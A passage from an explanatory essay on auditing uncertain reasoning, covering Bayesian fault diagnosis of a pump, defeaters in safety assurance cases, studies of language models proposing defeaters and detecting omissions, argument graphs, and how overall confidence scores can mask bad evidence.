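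A Bayesian can reply that probability already represents weight if one considers how far the probability might move. Checking the record would change the first pump's 0.78 to either 0.26 or 0.87, a spread with a standard deviation of 0.22. The second pump's 0.78 has no spread because the network has no tests left to run. The average over possible results always equals the present probability, so the spread is what distinguishes the two pumps. The spread is more useful to an auditor than an ignorance mass of 0.15 because it shows what to check, in this case the record.

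But the reply only works for evidence the modeller has thought of. If someone deletes "bearing recently replaced" from the first pump's network, no unobserved variable remains, so the spread drops to zero and the same-decision probability rises from 0.85 to 1. The conclusion then looks completely stable because the model is missing a variable. An auditor should therefore ask for the list of variables used to calculate any same-decision probability.

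### Gaps in the rules and the states

In a rule-based system, a program can find some of the gaps. Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe wrote their checker for ONCOCIN, a system that advised doctors on cancer treatment. For each kind of conclusion, the checker lists every combination of values for the conditions that the rules mention, and reports any combination that no rule covers. A pump adviser might have these rules:

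| Vibration | Metal in the oil | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| High | Yes | Open the pump |
| High | No | Check the sensor's mounting |
| Low | Yes | No rule |
| Low | No | Leave the pump closed |

The checker would report the third row. An expert then has to decide whether it is a real gap, because some combinations never occur or need no advice. Ten yes-or-no conditions produce 1,024 rows, so a person working without a program would probably miss some.

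The checker can find a missing row in the table but not a missing column, because it leaves out any condition that no rule mentions. Recent replacement is one such condition, and including it would double the table to eight rows. A Bayesian network can also hide gaps, because it can't calculate anything until every row of its tables has a number. An expert who knows nothing about low vibration with metal in the oil still has to enter a guess, which makes the finished table look complete.

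A modeller can also allow for unlisted possibilities by adding a catch-all. For Mr Holmes's burglar alarm, Jensen and colleagues suggest an "other" variable for causes such as lightning, floods and baseballs breaking windows. The burglary variable could also have an "other" state, in case Holmes's mistress has forgotten the code. The builders of MUNIN, the network for muscle and nerve disorders, used both and reported fair success.

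The probabilities for a catch-all state are hard to choose because nobody knows how often an unspecified cause produces a particular finding. Suppose the pump network has an "other fault" state with a prior of 0.02. If each finding has probability 0.5 under that state, the two findings raise its probability to 0.08. If each has probability 0.9, they raise it to 0.21, and the probability of a faulty bearing is 0.62 instead of 0.73. The workshop has no records that could show which number is right. MUNIN's builders set their probabilities by feeding the network conflicting data and adjusting the tables until "other" responded suitably. This fits the catch-all to the conflicts they tried, so its response to a new one is hard to predict.

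Catch-alls are also too local to show a conflict across all the findings unless the modeller connects them, which requires a much larger network. Even without these connections, the extra states can greatly increase the amount of calculation. A catch-all is still worth having for a short list of diagnoses, where "none of these" is a real option. But a high probability for "other" only gives the auditor a reason to look further, without indicating a specific cause such as a rubbing impeller.

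### Critical questions

Argumentation theorists have catalogued common types of argument, and some attach critical questions to each type about assumptions that the argument relies on but may not state. Douglas Walton, Chris Reed and Fabrizio Macagno list six for an argument from expert opinion: how credible the expert is, whether the subject is in the expert's field, what exactly the expert said, whether the expert is personally reliable, whether other experts agree, and whether the opinion is based on evidence.

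An auditor could put these questions to whoever supplied the pump's false-alarm rates. The answer to the last one might reveal that the expert tested only healthy pumps, and the auditor would then ask what happens in pumps with other faults. The vibration finding is an argument from a sign to its cause, so the obvious question is what else could produce the vibration. If the person answering knows about impellers, the answer can reveal a possibility that the network lacks.

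The most useful questions for finding missing evidence are those that test an argument from ignorance, which concludes that a claim is false because we would know if it were true, and we don't. For example, a traveller who doesn't see a station on a train's timetable can reasonably conclude that the train doesn't stop there, because railways try to publish complete timetables. The critical question is how thorough the search for evidence has been. In the Sally Clark case, Dr Keeling assumed there were no significant test results because she had seen none. Asking who had searched for results, and in which records, would have led to the laboratory.

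Because the questions come from the type of argument and not from the model, they can point to things the model leaves out. But they are general. "What else could cause this?" applies to every sign, and a tired auditor can answer "nothing likely" every time without checking.

### Searching for defeaters

A more systematic method is to write a list of doubts. Safety engineers do this for assurance cases, which are structured arguments, with evidence, that a system has a property such as safety. A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step in the argument. *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, 2012) sorts defeaters by what they attack, using an example adapted from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin about whether a man named Harry is British.

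| Defeater | Attacks | "Harry was born in Bermuda, so he is British" | "Vibration is high and there is metal in the oil, so the bearing is faulty" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim | Harry has renounced his citizenship | A fitter opened the pump and found a sound bearing |
| Undercutting | The inference | Both his parents were foreigners who had not settled there | A rubbing impeller can produce both findings |
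| Undermining | The evidence | Harry was born in London | The technician never drew an oil sample |

An auditor who goes through each claim, inference and piece of evidence in turn is less likely to stop after checking the readings. But the auditor shouldn't use these categories to decide what goes on the list. Goodenough and colleagues say that a rebutting defeater makes the claim false. A recent replacement only makes a faulty bearing less likely, so it fits awkwardly in the table, but it could still reverse the decision.

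Goodenough and colleagues use the list to measure confidence by eliminative induction. The principle goes back to Francis Bacon, and the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen developed it. Under this principle, confidence in a claim grows as people identify reasons to doubt it and eliminate them. If they have identified n doubts and eliminated i of them, confidence is i/n. Cohen called this a Baconian probability, but it is not the chance that the claim is true. A confidence of 0/4 means that nobody has eliminated any of the four doubts yet, and the claim may still be true. Simplifying the fraction would lose information, because 2/4 leaves two doubts to deal with and 1/2 leaves only one.

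One example is the claim that, in a computer program with four blocks of code, no block contains an error bad enough to make every run through it fail. One successful test passes through three of the blocks, so it eliminates three of the four doubts about the claim. Confidence, measured as the share of doubts eliminated, rises from 0/4 to 3/4. The test itself is also open to doubt, because the method for judging success may be wrong, the result may come from an old version of the program, or the record of which blocks ran may be mistaken.

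Someone may also have missed a block in the example. If there is a fifth, the 3/4 should have been 3/5. An assurance case can explicitly state that such a list is complete as a sideclaim, a condition that must hold for the inference to be sound. For a computer program, a tool can check the list of blocks against the code, but nobody has a comparable source for everything that might be wrong with an argument about a pump.

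The weakness of i/n is therefore that n counts only the doubts someone has listed. An auditor who lists four doubts about the pump and eliminates three has a confidence of 3/4. If a colleague then thinks of the recent replacement and the rubbing impeller, confidence falls to 3/6, although the audit has improved. Another auditor who lists two easy doubts and eliminates both can report 2/2. Goodenough and colleagues accept that the list is never complete and compare it to a list of hazards, which engineers extend with experience. That is a fair reason to make a list, but scores from different lists still aren't comparable. An auditor should read the list itself, including the doubts that someone dismissed.

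Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) propose a standard record for this purpose in *Defeater Cards*, based on 46 papers and their own experience. Its 16 criteria include who found the defeater and by what method, what prompted it, why people kept or dismissed it, and what risk remains after any remedy. The discovery method matters for the denominator because it shows whether someone searched systematically or noticed the problem by chance. Dismissed doubts matter too, as they did with the bacteria in Harry Clark's samples. The researchers have applied the cards to two case studies and leave user tests for future work.

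Who searches for missing evidence also matters. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines an argument that an AI system cannot help with serious cyberattacks. The paper expects developers to have blind spots about their own systems and recommends assigning people inside and outside the company to find flaws. Because there may not be time to investigate every doubt, it ranks doubts by how much each could reduce confidence, whether it threatens the logic of the argument, how likely it is to hold up, and how much work it would take to resolve. A ranking like this would put the pump's maintenance record near the top, because the record could reverse the decision and takes minutes to check.

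### Language models that propose defeaters

Searching by hand takes time, and people tend to overlook objections to their own work. *CoDefeater* (2024) was an early proposal to have language models suggest defeaters for people to review. If a model suggests a bad one, the engineer wastes some time, but the argument does not gain false support. The larger danger is that an engineer will assume a long list of suggestions is complete.

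*AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (Viger, 2025) reported on 171 model-written defeaters for two assurance cases, one for a car's adaptive cruise control and one for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider. Reviewers checked whether each defeater stated a specific flaw, its location in the argument and the reason it mattered. About 52 per cent stated all three concretely, and about 5 per cent were beyond repair, for instance because they were irrelevant or incoherent. In a separate study, eight practitioners used the tool while developing assurance cases and adopted about 32 per cent of its suggestions.

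The false-alarm rate in these figures depends on what counts as a false alarm. It is 5 per cent if only the hopeless suggestions count, 48 per cent if every suggestion that was vague in some respect counts, and 68 per cent if every suggestion that practitioners did not adopt counts. The last rate is probably too high, because an engineer may reject a sound objection that the argument already answers.

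Measuring a model's hit rate requires a list of the defeaters it should have found. *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Lehman, 2025) describes a test in which a model looked for defeaters to 58 propositions about the Large Hadron Collider. The model fully matched more than half of the defeaters that people had already identified. Graydon and Lehman object that the examples came from papers published before the model's training ended, so it may have been repeating what it had read. They also point out that small academic examples lack much of what a real safety argument contains. Even without these problems, the hit rate would cover only the defeaters that people had thought of.

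In Viger's study with practitioners, people alone found about 23 per cent of the defeaters, and the model alone found about 30 per cent. This is better evidence for using a model, because an auditor wants a second searcher to find what the first one missed. It is also a reason to keep the human search, since the model missed defeaters that people found.

Experts disagree about which suggestions are good. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, compared two safety experts' ratings of Viger's 171 defeaters. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, ranged from −0.02 to 0.44. For the cruise control system, the experts agreed on the quality of the stated reason in 56 per cent of cases, compared with the 57 per cent expected by chance. Any false-alarm rate based on one expert's ratings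 would therefore depend heavily on which expert did the rating.

Rohlinger and colleagues trained a program to do the rating instead. Its average F1 score, which combines the share of correct items a classifier finds with the share of its picks that are correct, was 0.84. But they trained it on the defeaters that both experts had rated the same, which are probably easier to rate. The ratings also measure only how specific and reasonable a defeater is, so a high rating doesn't show that the defeater is true or that the list is complete.

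Tests on other material suggest that models find it harder to notice something missing than something wrong. *AbsenceBench* (2025) gave models an original document and a copy with parts deleted, and they did poorly at identifying the deletions. The benchmark does not test for missing evidence or reasoning steps. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), models checked answer keys with planted errors and caught wrongly included items six to seven times as often as omitted ones. To question an omission, a reviewer first has to think of the missing item.

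The same work found an exception for lists defined by a simple rule, such as every word with a double letter. Models could write the rule as a short program almost perfectly and let a computer produce the list. GPT-5.1 could also list items nearly as well as it judged them when it was allowed to reason before answering. A program can generate every combination for Suwa's rule tables, but no short rule generates a full list of defeaters, such as everything that could be wrong with a pump.

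Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested how well a model detects omissions and other errors in clinical notes that AI systems write from recorded consultations. They built 500 pairs of notes, each with a clean version and one containing a single error, and asked the model to score them. Across eight ways of asking, the model gave the flawed note the worse score in 79 to 94 per cent of pairs when the error was an added or altered fact, but in only 50 to 63 per cent when it was an omission. Ties count as half, so guessing would give 50 per cent. With only one note to judge, the model flagged 8.3 per cent of notes with an omission and 6.5 per cent of clean ones under the best scoring method.

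The model detected omissions better when it listed the facts in the transcript and then checked whether each one appeared in the note, instead of answering the open question "is anything missing?" Better wording and repeated votes did not make the detection usable.

| Method | Notes with an omission that it flagged | Clean notes that it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Best single-score judge | 8.3% | 6.5% |
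| Separate steps for listing and checking facts | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| Listing and checking in one prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% |

This is a clear improvement, although even the best method missed more than 60 per cent of the omissions. An auditor can use the same procedure wherever an independent list exists, such as the laboratory logs in the Sally Clark case. But a search for defeaters has no transcript or similar record to check against. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) describes the model-based methods as limited in coverage and dependent on human judgement. Newer models may do better than those that generated Viger's suggestions. Graydon and Lehman propose a cheaper alternative, a person with a checklist of common defeaters, and any such model should have to outperform it.

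## Drawing the argument behind the numbers

An auditor searching for defeaters needs written steps to challenge, but a numerical model leaves many of its steps unwritten. The pump calculation multiplies 8 by 4 and includes no reason why that is allowed. The auditor can write out the argument that would justify the calculation, then look for the parts that nobody has supported.

### Building the graph for the pump

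The earlier graph of the pump had three nodes and two arrows marked "supports". It takes six steps to build a more useful one.

1. State the conclusion as a sentence that someone could deny. The calculation doesn't prove that the bearing is faulty, so the claim is that the odds of a fault are 32 to 9 on the available evidence.
2. Attach each item of evidence to the claim it supports, and keep the record separate from its interpretation. For the oil, the record is a tick on a form, and the claim is that the oil contains metal.
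3. Write the warrant for each link, which is the general reason why the evidence supports the claim.
4. Add the conditions that must hold for the warrant to apply.
5. Attach objections, including any that came from critical questions or a defeater search.
6. Mark every leaf that has nothing under it.

```
CLAIM: On the available evidence, the odds of a fault are 32 to 9
│
├─ PREMISE: The prior odds are 1 to 9
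│    └─ evidence: the workshop's count of faulty bearings
│
├─ PREMISE: Vibration is high, which multiplies the odds by 8
│    ├─ evidence: the sensor log
│    └─ warrant: high vibration is 8 times as common with a
│         faulty bearing
│         └─ evidence: the workshop's test data
│
├─ PREMISE: The oil contains metal, which multiplies the odds by 4
│    ├─ evidence: a tick on the inspection form
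│    ├─ condition: the technician drew a sample           [NOTHING]
│    └─ warrant: metal is 4 times as common with a
│         faulty bearing                                  [NOTHING]
│
└─ WARRANT: Bayes' rule allows multiplying these numbers
     ├─ condition: the oil sample is independent of the
     │    vibration report, given the bearing's state     [NOTHING]
     ├─ condition: the list of possibilities is complete  [NOTHING]
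     │    └─ objection: a rubbing impeller can cause both findings
     └─ condition: nobody holds other relevant evidence   [NOTHING]
          └─ objection: a fitter may have replaced the bearing
```

The diagram now shows the independence of the oil sample as a claim with no support. In the Bayesian network, the same assumption was represented only by a missing arrow. The auditor can now ask the technician about the claim. An empty line under a claim doesn't mean it is false, and some of the five claims marked here may be easy to support.

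The graph would be much less useful if its author had stopped at step 3. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) offers a rule for step 4 that requires the premises of each inference to guarantee its conclusion. If they only suggest it, either the inference is wrong or a premise is missing. In the pump example, the prior and both ratios could be correct and the odds still wrong because the two findings overlap. The missing premise is the independence condition. Applying the rule still requires someone to imagine how the premises could be true and the conclusion false.

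Bloomfield and Rushby also require every leaf, or bottom node, of a finished argument to be evidence, a declared assumption, a reference to a separate argument, or a doubt that the developers have explicitly accepted. If the workshop leaves independence unsupported, it must label it an assumption, which a reviewer can then challenge.

### What the notations make explicit

The American legal scholar John Henry Wigmore developed a charting method for trial evidence in the early twentieth century. His charts use lines for reasoning and different shapes for facts, claims, explanations and refutations. Lawyers had largely forgotten them by the 1960s, but later scholars revived the method. Stephen Toulmin's 1958 layout adds separate places for the warrant and the backing that supports it, along with a qualifier for the strength of the conclusion and a rebuttal for exceptions.

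Safety engineers often use Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which has nodes for goals (claims), strategies, evidence, context, assumptions and justifications. Graydon's *Formal Assurance Arguments* points out that GSN allows one goal to support another directly. An engineer can therefore follow the notation correctly without ever writing a warrant.

Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method, builds arguments from a small set of standard steps, such as splitting a claim into parts or replacing a claim about a measurement with a claim about what the measurement means. Every step needs a written justification and can have a sideclaim that states its conditions. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025), Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that a sideclaim could logically be an ordinary premise, but they keep it separate because such conditions are often the main source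 of remaining doubt.

| Notation | Reason for a link | Objections | Where the pump's independence condition would go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wigmore chart | Usually implied by the line | Own symbols | An extra node, if the author thinks of it |
| Toulmin's layout | Warrant, with backing | Rebuttal | An exception: "unless the oil report repeats the vibration report" |
| GSN | Strategy or justification, both optional | No basic node type | An assumption attached to the strategy |
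| Assurance 2.0 | Required justification | Defeaters | A sideclaim on the step that multiplies the ratios |

Assurance 2.0 has an advantage in finding the pump's faults because its rules prompt the author to ask about conditions. The other notations can include the independence claim, but an author could easily leave it out.

Giving the warrant its own node lets people argue about it separately. *Support for Argument Structures Review and Assessment* (Cyra and Górski, 2011) does this in a notation based on Toulmin's. In one example, about a health service that relies partly on questionnaires, the graph includes the assumption that patients are not deliberately cheating. The notation also classifies warrants by how the premises work together. Some premises each cover a different part of the conclusion, while others are alternative arguments for all of it. Laboratory tests and a general medical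 examination overlap, so they fit neither description exactly. Cyra and Górski treat them as covering separate parts if the overlap is small and as alternatives if it is large. The graph then shows only the chosen category, so a later auditor could easily miss the assessor's judgement about the overlap.

### Extracting an argument from a Bayesian network

Drawing these graphs by hand is slow, so several researchers have tried to extract them from Bayesian networks automatically. Keppens's algorithm, described in *On Extracting Arguments from Bayesian Network Representations of Evidential Reasoning*, takes a network, a hypothesis and a set of findings. It keeps the variables that lie on paths between the hypothesis and the findings, and reverses the arrows to run from evidence to conclusion. It turns each variable into a statement by choosing the combination of values that is most probable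 given the hypothesis and the findings. It then adds other influences that help explain those statements, and describes the strength of each link in words. On Keppens's scale, the pump's likelihood ratio of 8 counts as "limited" support and its ratio of 4 as "weak".

This translation exposed a gap in a published network about fires and terpenes, which are flammable substances found in some woods and in some of the liquids that arsonists use. Keppens asked for the argument that a person had started a fire, and one step went from "nobody used a liquid containing terpenes" to "a person started the fire". The likelihood ratio for that step is 0.98, so the first claim counts slightly against the second. The step appeared because the network included only one specific way for a person to start a fire, which accounted for just 2 per cent of such fires. A reader needs no probability theory to see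 that the step makes no sense. This is a single example, found by the algorithm's designer, but the fault is a missing possibility, which sensitivity analysis cannot reveal.

Timmer, Meyer and colleagues (2016), in *A Two-phase Method for Extracting Explanatory Arguments from Bayesian Networks*, first build a support graph, which shows every route by which evidence could affect the variable of interest. In their example, the question is whether a suspect committed a crime. The algorithm works outwards from that variable and adds three kinds of neighbour:

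- its causes, such as a motive
- its effects, such as a DNA match
- other causes of the same effects, such as an identical twin who would also match

A psychologist's report supports the motive. The algorithm blocks the route from the twin through the DNA match to guilt because, although a twin makes a match more likely and a match makes guilt more likely, a twin does not make guilt more likely. Once the findings are known, a second phase removes branches without evidence, calculates the strength of each remaining step and selects the better-supported conclusions.

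The result is easier to read than the network, but it loses information that an auditor needs. Timmer and colleagues deliberately remove the direction of the network's arrows because readers often misinterpret it. They also combine the evidence for and against a conclusion in one argument, so a reader has to take the conclusion as holding "because of or despite" the premises. The method provides no way to attack an inference step, and it treats observations as beyond dispute. If someone mistyped the pump's vibration reading, the wrong reading would appear in the extracted argument as a fact that nobody can challenge.

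Neither method can extract a warrant's backing, because the network doesn't contain it. A reader also couldn't detect the pump's missing arrow from the extracted graph, which would show two findings supporting one conclusion.

Even the word "independent" can have more than one meaning. Keppens suggests calling two arguments independent if their separate strengths combine by MYCIN's formula, x + y − xy. For the pump, the probability of a fault is 0.29 if only the vibration finding is positive and 0.09 if only the oil finding is. The formula gives 0.36 for both together, but the network gives 0.78. The test therefore classes the findings as linked, although in the network they are independent given the state of the bearing. An auditor who took "linked" as a sign of double counting would be looking for an error that the network doesn't contain.

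The extracted graph can still help an auditor check the prior if it shows both the likelihood ratio and the final odds. Timmer and colleagues apply their method to a lawsuit in which a passenger blamed a car crash on the driver's speeding, while the driver said that the drunk passenger had pulled the handbrake. The evidence favours "not speeding" by a likelihood ratio of only 2.8, but the final odds are about 280,000 to 1. The difference comes from the prior, which puts the chance that the driver was speeding at 1 in 100,000. An auditor who compared the likelihood ratio with the final odds would know to question that prior first.

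*Finding, Scoring and Explaining Arguments in Bayesian Networks* (2021) presents a later method that addresses when a complex argument can be split into simpler ones. Splitting apart findings that affect each other would make them look like independent evidence.

### Recording disputes about a Bayesian analysis

Prakken (2018), in *A new use case for argumentation support tools*, works in the opposite direction, starting with a completed Bayesian analysis and recording people's arguments about its inputs. He draws on two Dutch criminal cases in which judges appointed him to assess reports by a prosecution expert, a climate physicist.

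In the Breda Six case, a court retried three men and three women for killing a woman in her son's restaurant in 1993. The expert put the probability that at least one of them was involved at 99.7 per cent. In the Oosterland case, about a series of fires in a small town, the expert was at least 99.8 per cent sure that the suspect was involved in several of them. Both reports multiplied prior odds by a likelihood ratio for each item of evidence, as the pump calculation does, and Prakken's objections concerned the inputs.

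| Input | The expert's grounds | The objection |
|---|---|---|
| Prior odds | Specific evidence from the case | The expert multiplied these odds by the ratios for other evidence without showing that the two were independent |
| A ratio of 500 to 1,000 for a coincidence involving two suspects who worked next door to the restaurant | The coincidence was unlikely if all six were innocent, and certain if the prosecution was right, just as a burglar who used a house key must have had the key | Someone who worked elsewhere could also have lured the victim to the restaurant |
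| A 1 in 200 chance that an innocent suspect would be best friends with another suspect | Oosterland has 2,400 inhabitants, and about 200 could have been his best friend | The figure of 200 is an assumption |

Prakken describes two ways to record the objection about independence. One is to add the independence assumptions to the expert's argument as premises and note that nothing supports them, which gives the same result as the empty line in the pump graph. The other is to leave the assumptions out and object that the conclusion doesn't follow. The first is more useful to an auditor because it shows which assumptions the expert would have to defend.

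A record of the dispute can also preserve objections that failed. Prakken argued that one of the expert's probabilities did not follow from the others, and later admitted that it did. A judge who saw only the final criticisms would not know that someone had already checked this step.

Both courts disregarded the expert's conclusions. The Breda court nevertheless convicted all six, mainly because it judged that new evidence confirmed earlier confessions. The Oosterland court convicted the suspect of seven fires and acquitted him of nine. These verdicts don't show whether recording the arguments helps anyone find faults, because Prakken drew up his analysis after the disputes. He was also one of the two people arguing. He proposes software that would let a reader click on a probability and see the argument for it. *Supporting Discussions About Forensic Bayesian Networks Using Argumentation*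 (Wieten, Bex and colleagues, 2019) develops a similar approach to experts' disagreements about how to design a network.

### Reasons or numbers

In the 1980s, computer scientists argued about whether expert systems should represent uncertainty with numbers. Paul Cohen and Milton Grinberg thought that numbers discarded too much information. Their paper *A Theory of Heuristic Reasoning About Uncertainty* gives the example of an investment-advice rule, with a strength of 0.6, which concludes that an older client is unwilling to take risks. The expert summarised the reasons for and against the rule as 0.6, and neither the program nor a checker can recover those reasons from the number.

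They proposed storing the reasons as endorsements, which are records of the kind of evidence or inference behind a conclusion. In their example, a program estimates a client's interest income at $35,000, while the client reports $40,000. The estimate relies on an assumed interest rate, and rates change often. A program that recorded this could accept the client's figure, but one that stored only a confidence of 0.4 in its estimate would have no record of why the estimate was doubtful.

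Cohen and Grinberg also describe a man convicted on eyewitness testimony of a crime committed by someone who looked very much like him. The testimony had seemed strong until the police found the second man. It depended on the assumption that people look distinctive. Cohen and Grinberg found it hard to imagine how the AI systems of the time could revise a number when such an assumption failed.

A Bayesian network can represent how a new fact weakens a piece of evidence. In Timmer and colleagues' example, the suspect has a 1 per cent chance of having an identical twin, who would produce the same DNA match. The match initially multiplies the odds of guilt by about 100. If investigators find a twin, the match is certain whether or not the suspect is guilty, so its likelihood ratio falls to 1. The network makes this correction because it represents the twin as a separate variable with an arrow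 to the match. Defenders of probability can therefore reply that a network contains a structured account of how the evidence fits together, as well as a number for each conclusion.

This reply answers the objection about revising beliefs but not the one about lost reasons. The network has no record of why someone chose 1 per cent for the twin, just as the pump network has no record of why metal is four times as common with a faulty bearing. It also can't allow for a twin unless someone has thought of the possibility. By contrast, an auditor could identify the error from an endorsement noting that the technician ticked the box because of the alarm, but not how far correcting it would lower the probability of a fault. Endorsements are also hard to rank. Cohen and Grinberg give the example of weighing a drunk eyewitness against a dozen respectable but circumstantial reports.

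An auditor doesn't need to choose between them. *Belief Maintenance With Uncertainty* keeps endorsements and attaches measures of belief and certainty to them. Prakken, Bex and Mackor describe a more fundamental objection, that criminal proof requires justified belief, which is different from a probability. Even someone who accepts that objection can use a network to find double counting.

### Which faults each graph exposes

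An argument graph and a Bayesian network make different faults in the pump calculation visible.

| Fault | In an argument graph | In a Bayesian network |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has grounds for the oil ratio of 4 | A warrant with nothing under it | Two table entries that look like any others |
| The technician never drew a sample | A gap between the tick and the claim about metal | Hidden, unless the sample has its own variable |
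| The oil finding repeats the vibration report | Two separate supports, unless someone writes the independence condition | A missing arrow between the findings |
| The maintenance record is missing | Visible only if someone writes the condition or the objection | Visible only if someone includes the variable |

Argument graphs usually omit dependence between findings because most notations rely on the author to mention it. In a network, a program can list every pair of findings with no arrow between them. The list doesn't show whether the modeller considered a missing arrow or forgot it, but it gives the auditor every pair to ask about. The most practical way to combine the two graphs is to record each doubtful missing arrow in the argument graph as a condition that needs support.

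The car crash network shows why this is worth doing. It gives the driver a 3 per cent chance of blaming the passenger if the passenger did not pull the handbrake, whether or not the driver was speeding. But a driver who had caused the crash by speeding would have more reason to blame someone else. An auditor can see in the network that no arrow runs from speeding to the driver's testimony, while the extracted argument simply places the testimony under the claim about the handbrake.

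Bloomfield and Rushby's 2025 report compares the two graphs for a claim that some software is correct. Part of the argument is that the software passed its tests. That result depends on the test oracle, the procedure for deciding whether each test result is right. The argument graph marks the oracle's correctness as an assumption without evidence. The network also shows that the software and the oracle are both derived from the same specification, so a mistake in the specification could affect both. Bloomfield and Rushby say that no program can derive the network from an assurance argument, because the argument lacks these relationships. They recommend drawing a network for any step whose premises depend on each other in complicated ways.

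The same example contains a fault that neither graph shows. Bloomfield and Rushby report that incorrect software would pass its tests 33.07 per cent of the time. Their printed table gives incorrect software a 5 per cent chance of passing with a correct oracle and a 30 per cent chance with a bad one, so the overall chance can't exceed 30 per cent. The printed figures actually give 13.7 per cent, and all the reported results fit if the 30 is replaced with about 86. The probabilities were chosen only for illustration, so the discrepancy doesn't undermine their comparison. But both diagrams look the same whichever number is in the table, so an auditor also has to check the arithmetic.

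### What checking the form can catch

Some researchers want to go further and write assurance arguments in formal logic, so that a computer can check whether each conclusion follows from its premises. Graydon surveyed twenty papers that propose some version of this and found no substantial evidence in any of them that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. He credits John Rushby with openly treating the benefit as a hypothesis that needs testing.

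Graydon's main doubt is whether formal checking would catch the mistakes people actually make. A computer can check the form of an argument but not what its words refer to. In his example, a program is given the premises that banks are adjacent to rivers and that the Desert Bank is a bank. It deduces that the Desert Bank is adjacent to a river, which is formally valid even though the premises use "bank" in two different senses.

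An earlier review by William Greenwell and colleagues found 45 fallacies in three real safety arguments. The most common type, with 16 instances, was using reasons that were not appropriate to the claim. Ten fallacies involved misleading language, and five were omissions of key evidence. Graydon concludes that none of the types found was strictly a fault of logical form. The sample is small, but it gives little reason to expect proof checking to find most faults.

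A simpler structural check, like the one in Moghaddam's design, would still flag the pump's independence condition, provided that someone had written it down.

Formal logic also limits who can read the argument. Graydon notes that managers, mechanical engineers and safety assessors may not have learned it, and he suggests measuring how well such readers understand formal and informal versions of the same argument. In the pump workshop, the technician is the one who knows he never drew a sample, so he needs to be able to read the line that claims he did.

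## How an overall confidence figure can hide a bad input

An assurance case for a real system can cite thousands of pieces of evidence, and the person who approves the system is unlikely to read them all. Researchers have therefore proposed ways to calculate a single figure for how much confidence the whole argument deserves. The analyst rates each piece of evidence, and formulas carry the ratings up the graph to the top claim.

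In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined twelve of these techniques. Five use Bayesian networks, six use belief functions or closely related methods, and one uses weighted averages. For each technique, they tried to reproduce the designers' published example, then changed its facts to see whether the confidence figure still made sense. They kept the designers' weights and formulas where possible so that nobody could blame an odd result on misuse.

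They found counterexamples for nine of the twelve. Two of the other three came without an example they could reproduce, and the third had an example they could not usefully vary. They report that six of the nine let good evidence mask missing or contrary evidence.

### Twenty-one hazards

The clearest case uses a technique from *Assessing the Overall Sufficiency of Safety Arguments* (Ayoub, Chang and colleagues, 2013). For each piece of evidence, the analyst divides a mass of 1 between "sufficient" and "insufficient", and can leave some of it uncommitted. When several claims each cover a separate part of the claim above them, the technique takes a weighted average of their masses.

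Graydon and Holloway extended the published example from two hazards to 21, with equal weights. Formal verification, a mathematical proof about the design, shows that the developers have eliminated each of the first twenty, with a sufficiency of 0.8. Two kinds of evidence about the last hazard combine to 0.815. The sufficiency of the top claim, that the developers have dealt with every identified hazard, is:

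(20 × 0.8 + 0.815) / 21 = 0.801

Now suppose that someone entered the wrong premises into the theorem prover for hazard 20, so the proof doesn't show what it should. The analyst finds out and cuts the sufficiency of that evidence to 0.05:

(19 × 0.8 + 0.05 + 0.815) / 21 = 0.765

In another variant, the proofs are all sound, but operating records show hazard 21 occurring far more often than the limit allows.

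| What the analyst knows | Sufficient | Insufficient | Uncommitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good evidence for all 21 hazards | 0.801 | 0.101 | 0.099 |
| The proof for hazard 20 is worthless | 0.765 | 0.139 | 0.096 |
| Hazard 21 occurs far too often | 0.777 | 0.127 | 0.096 |

Ayoub and colleagues set no exact threshold, but they would probably reject an argument whose uncommitted mass is very high relative to its sufficiency. All three rows pass that test easily, and the uncommitted mass is slightly lower in the two bad cases. With equal weights, one hazard has a twenty-first of the influence. If the analyst discovered that eight of the twenty proofs were worthless, the sufficiency would still be 0.515.

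Graydon and Holloway also argue that the figure depends on how analysts happen to count hazards. They merged the first nineteen into one, leaving the system and the evidence unchanged, and report that the sufficiency dropped from 0.765 to 0.079. The 0.079 is an arithmetic mistake. Only three hazards remain after the merger, so the average should be:

(0.8 + 0.05 + 0.815) / 3 = 0.555

Dividing the same sum by 21 gives the published figure. The uncommitted mass should also be 0.075, not the published 0.868. This undermines the paper's conclusion that merging the hazards makes an acceptable argument unacceptable, because 0.555 against 0.075 would probably still pass. Merging the hazards still moves the figure by 0.21, which is a lot for a change in bookkeeping.

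Better weights would remove even that change. Ayoub and colleagues define a weight as the share of the parent claim that a subclaim covers, so the merged hazard could keep the combined weight of the nineteen hazards it replaced. With weights of 19, 1 and 1, the sufficiency is 0.765 again, and the bad proof for hazard 20 is as hard to notice as before.

Their technique can respond strongly to a missing input if the reviewer has noticed it. In their original example, the argument covers only two of three listed hazards, so the reviewer multiplies the sufficiency by 2/3, which reduces it from 0.726 to 0.484. The reviewer also thinks that hazards occurring together account for 30 per cent of the problem and that three more hazards are missing from the list. Multiplying by 0.7 for the first gap and 0.5 for the second leaves 0.169, with 0.809 uncommitted. These reductions come from the reviewer's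 estimates of what is missing, so a reviewer who overlooked the gaps would still have 0.726.

### Inputs that barely count

Another technique, by Xingyu Zhao and colleagues, builds a Bayesian network for each step of the argument. In their example, the argument is that a system is safe because its developers have eliminated hazards A and B. One input is the analyst's confidence that the list of hazards is complete. Graydon and Holloway varied only that input.

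| Confidence that the hazard list is complete | Resulting confidence that the system is safe |
|---|---|
| 99.9% | 90.0% |
| 85% (the original example) | 89.5% |
| 0.1% | 86.4% |

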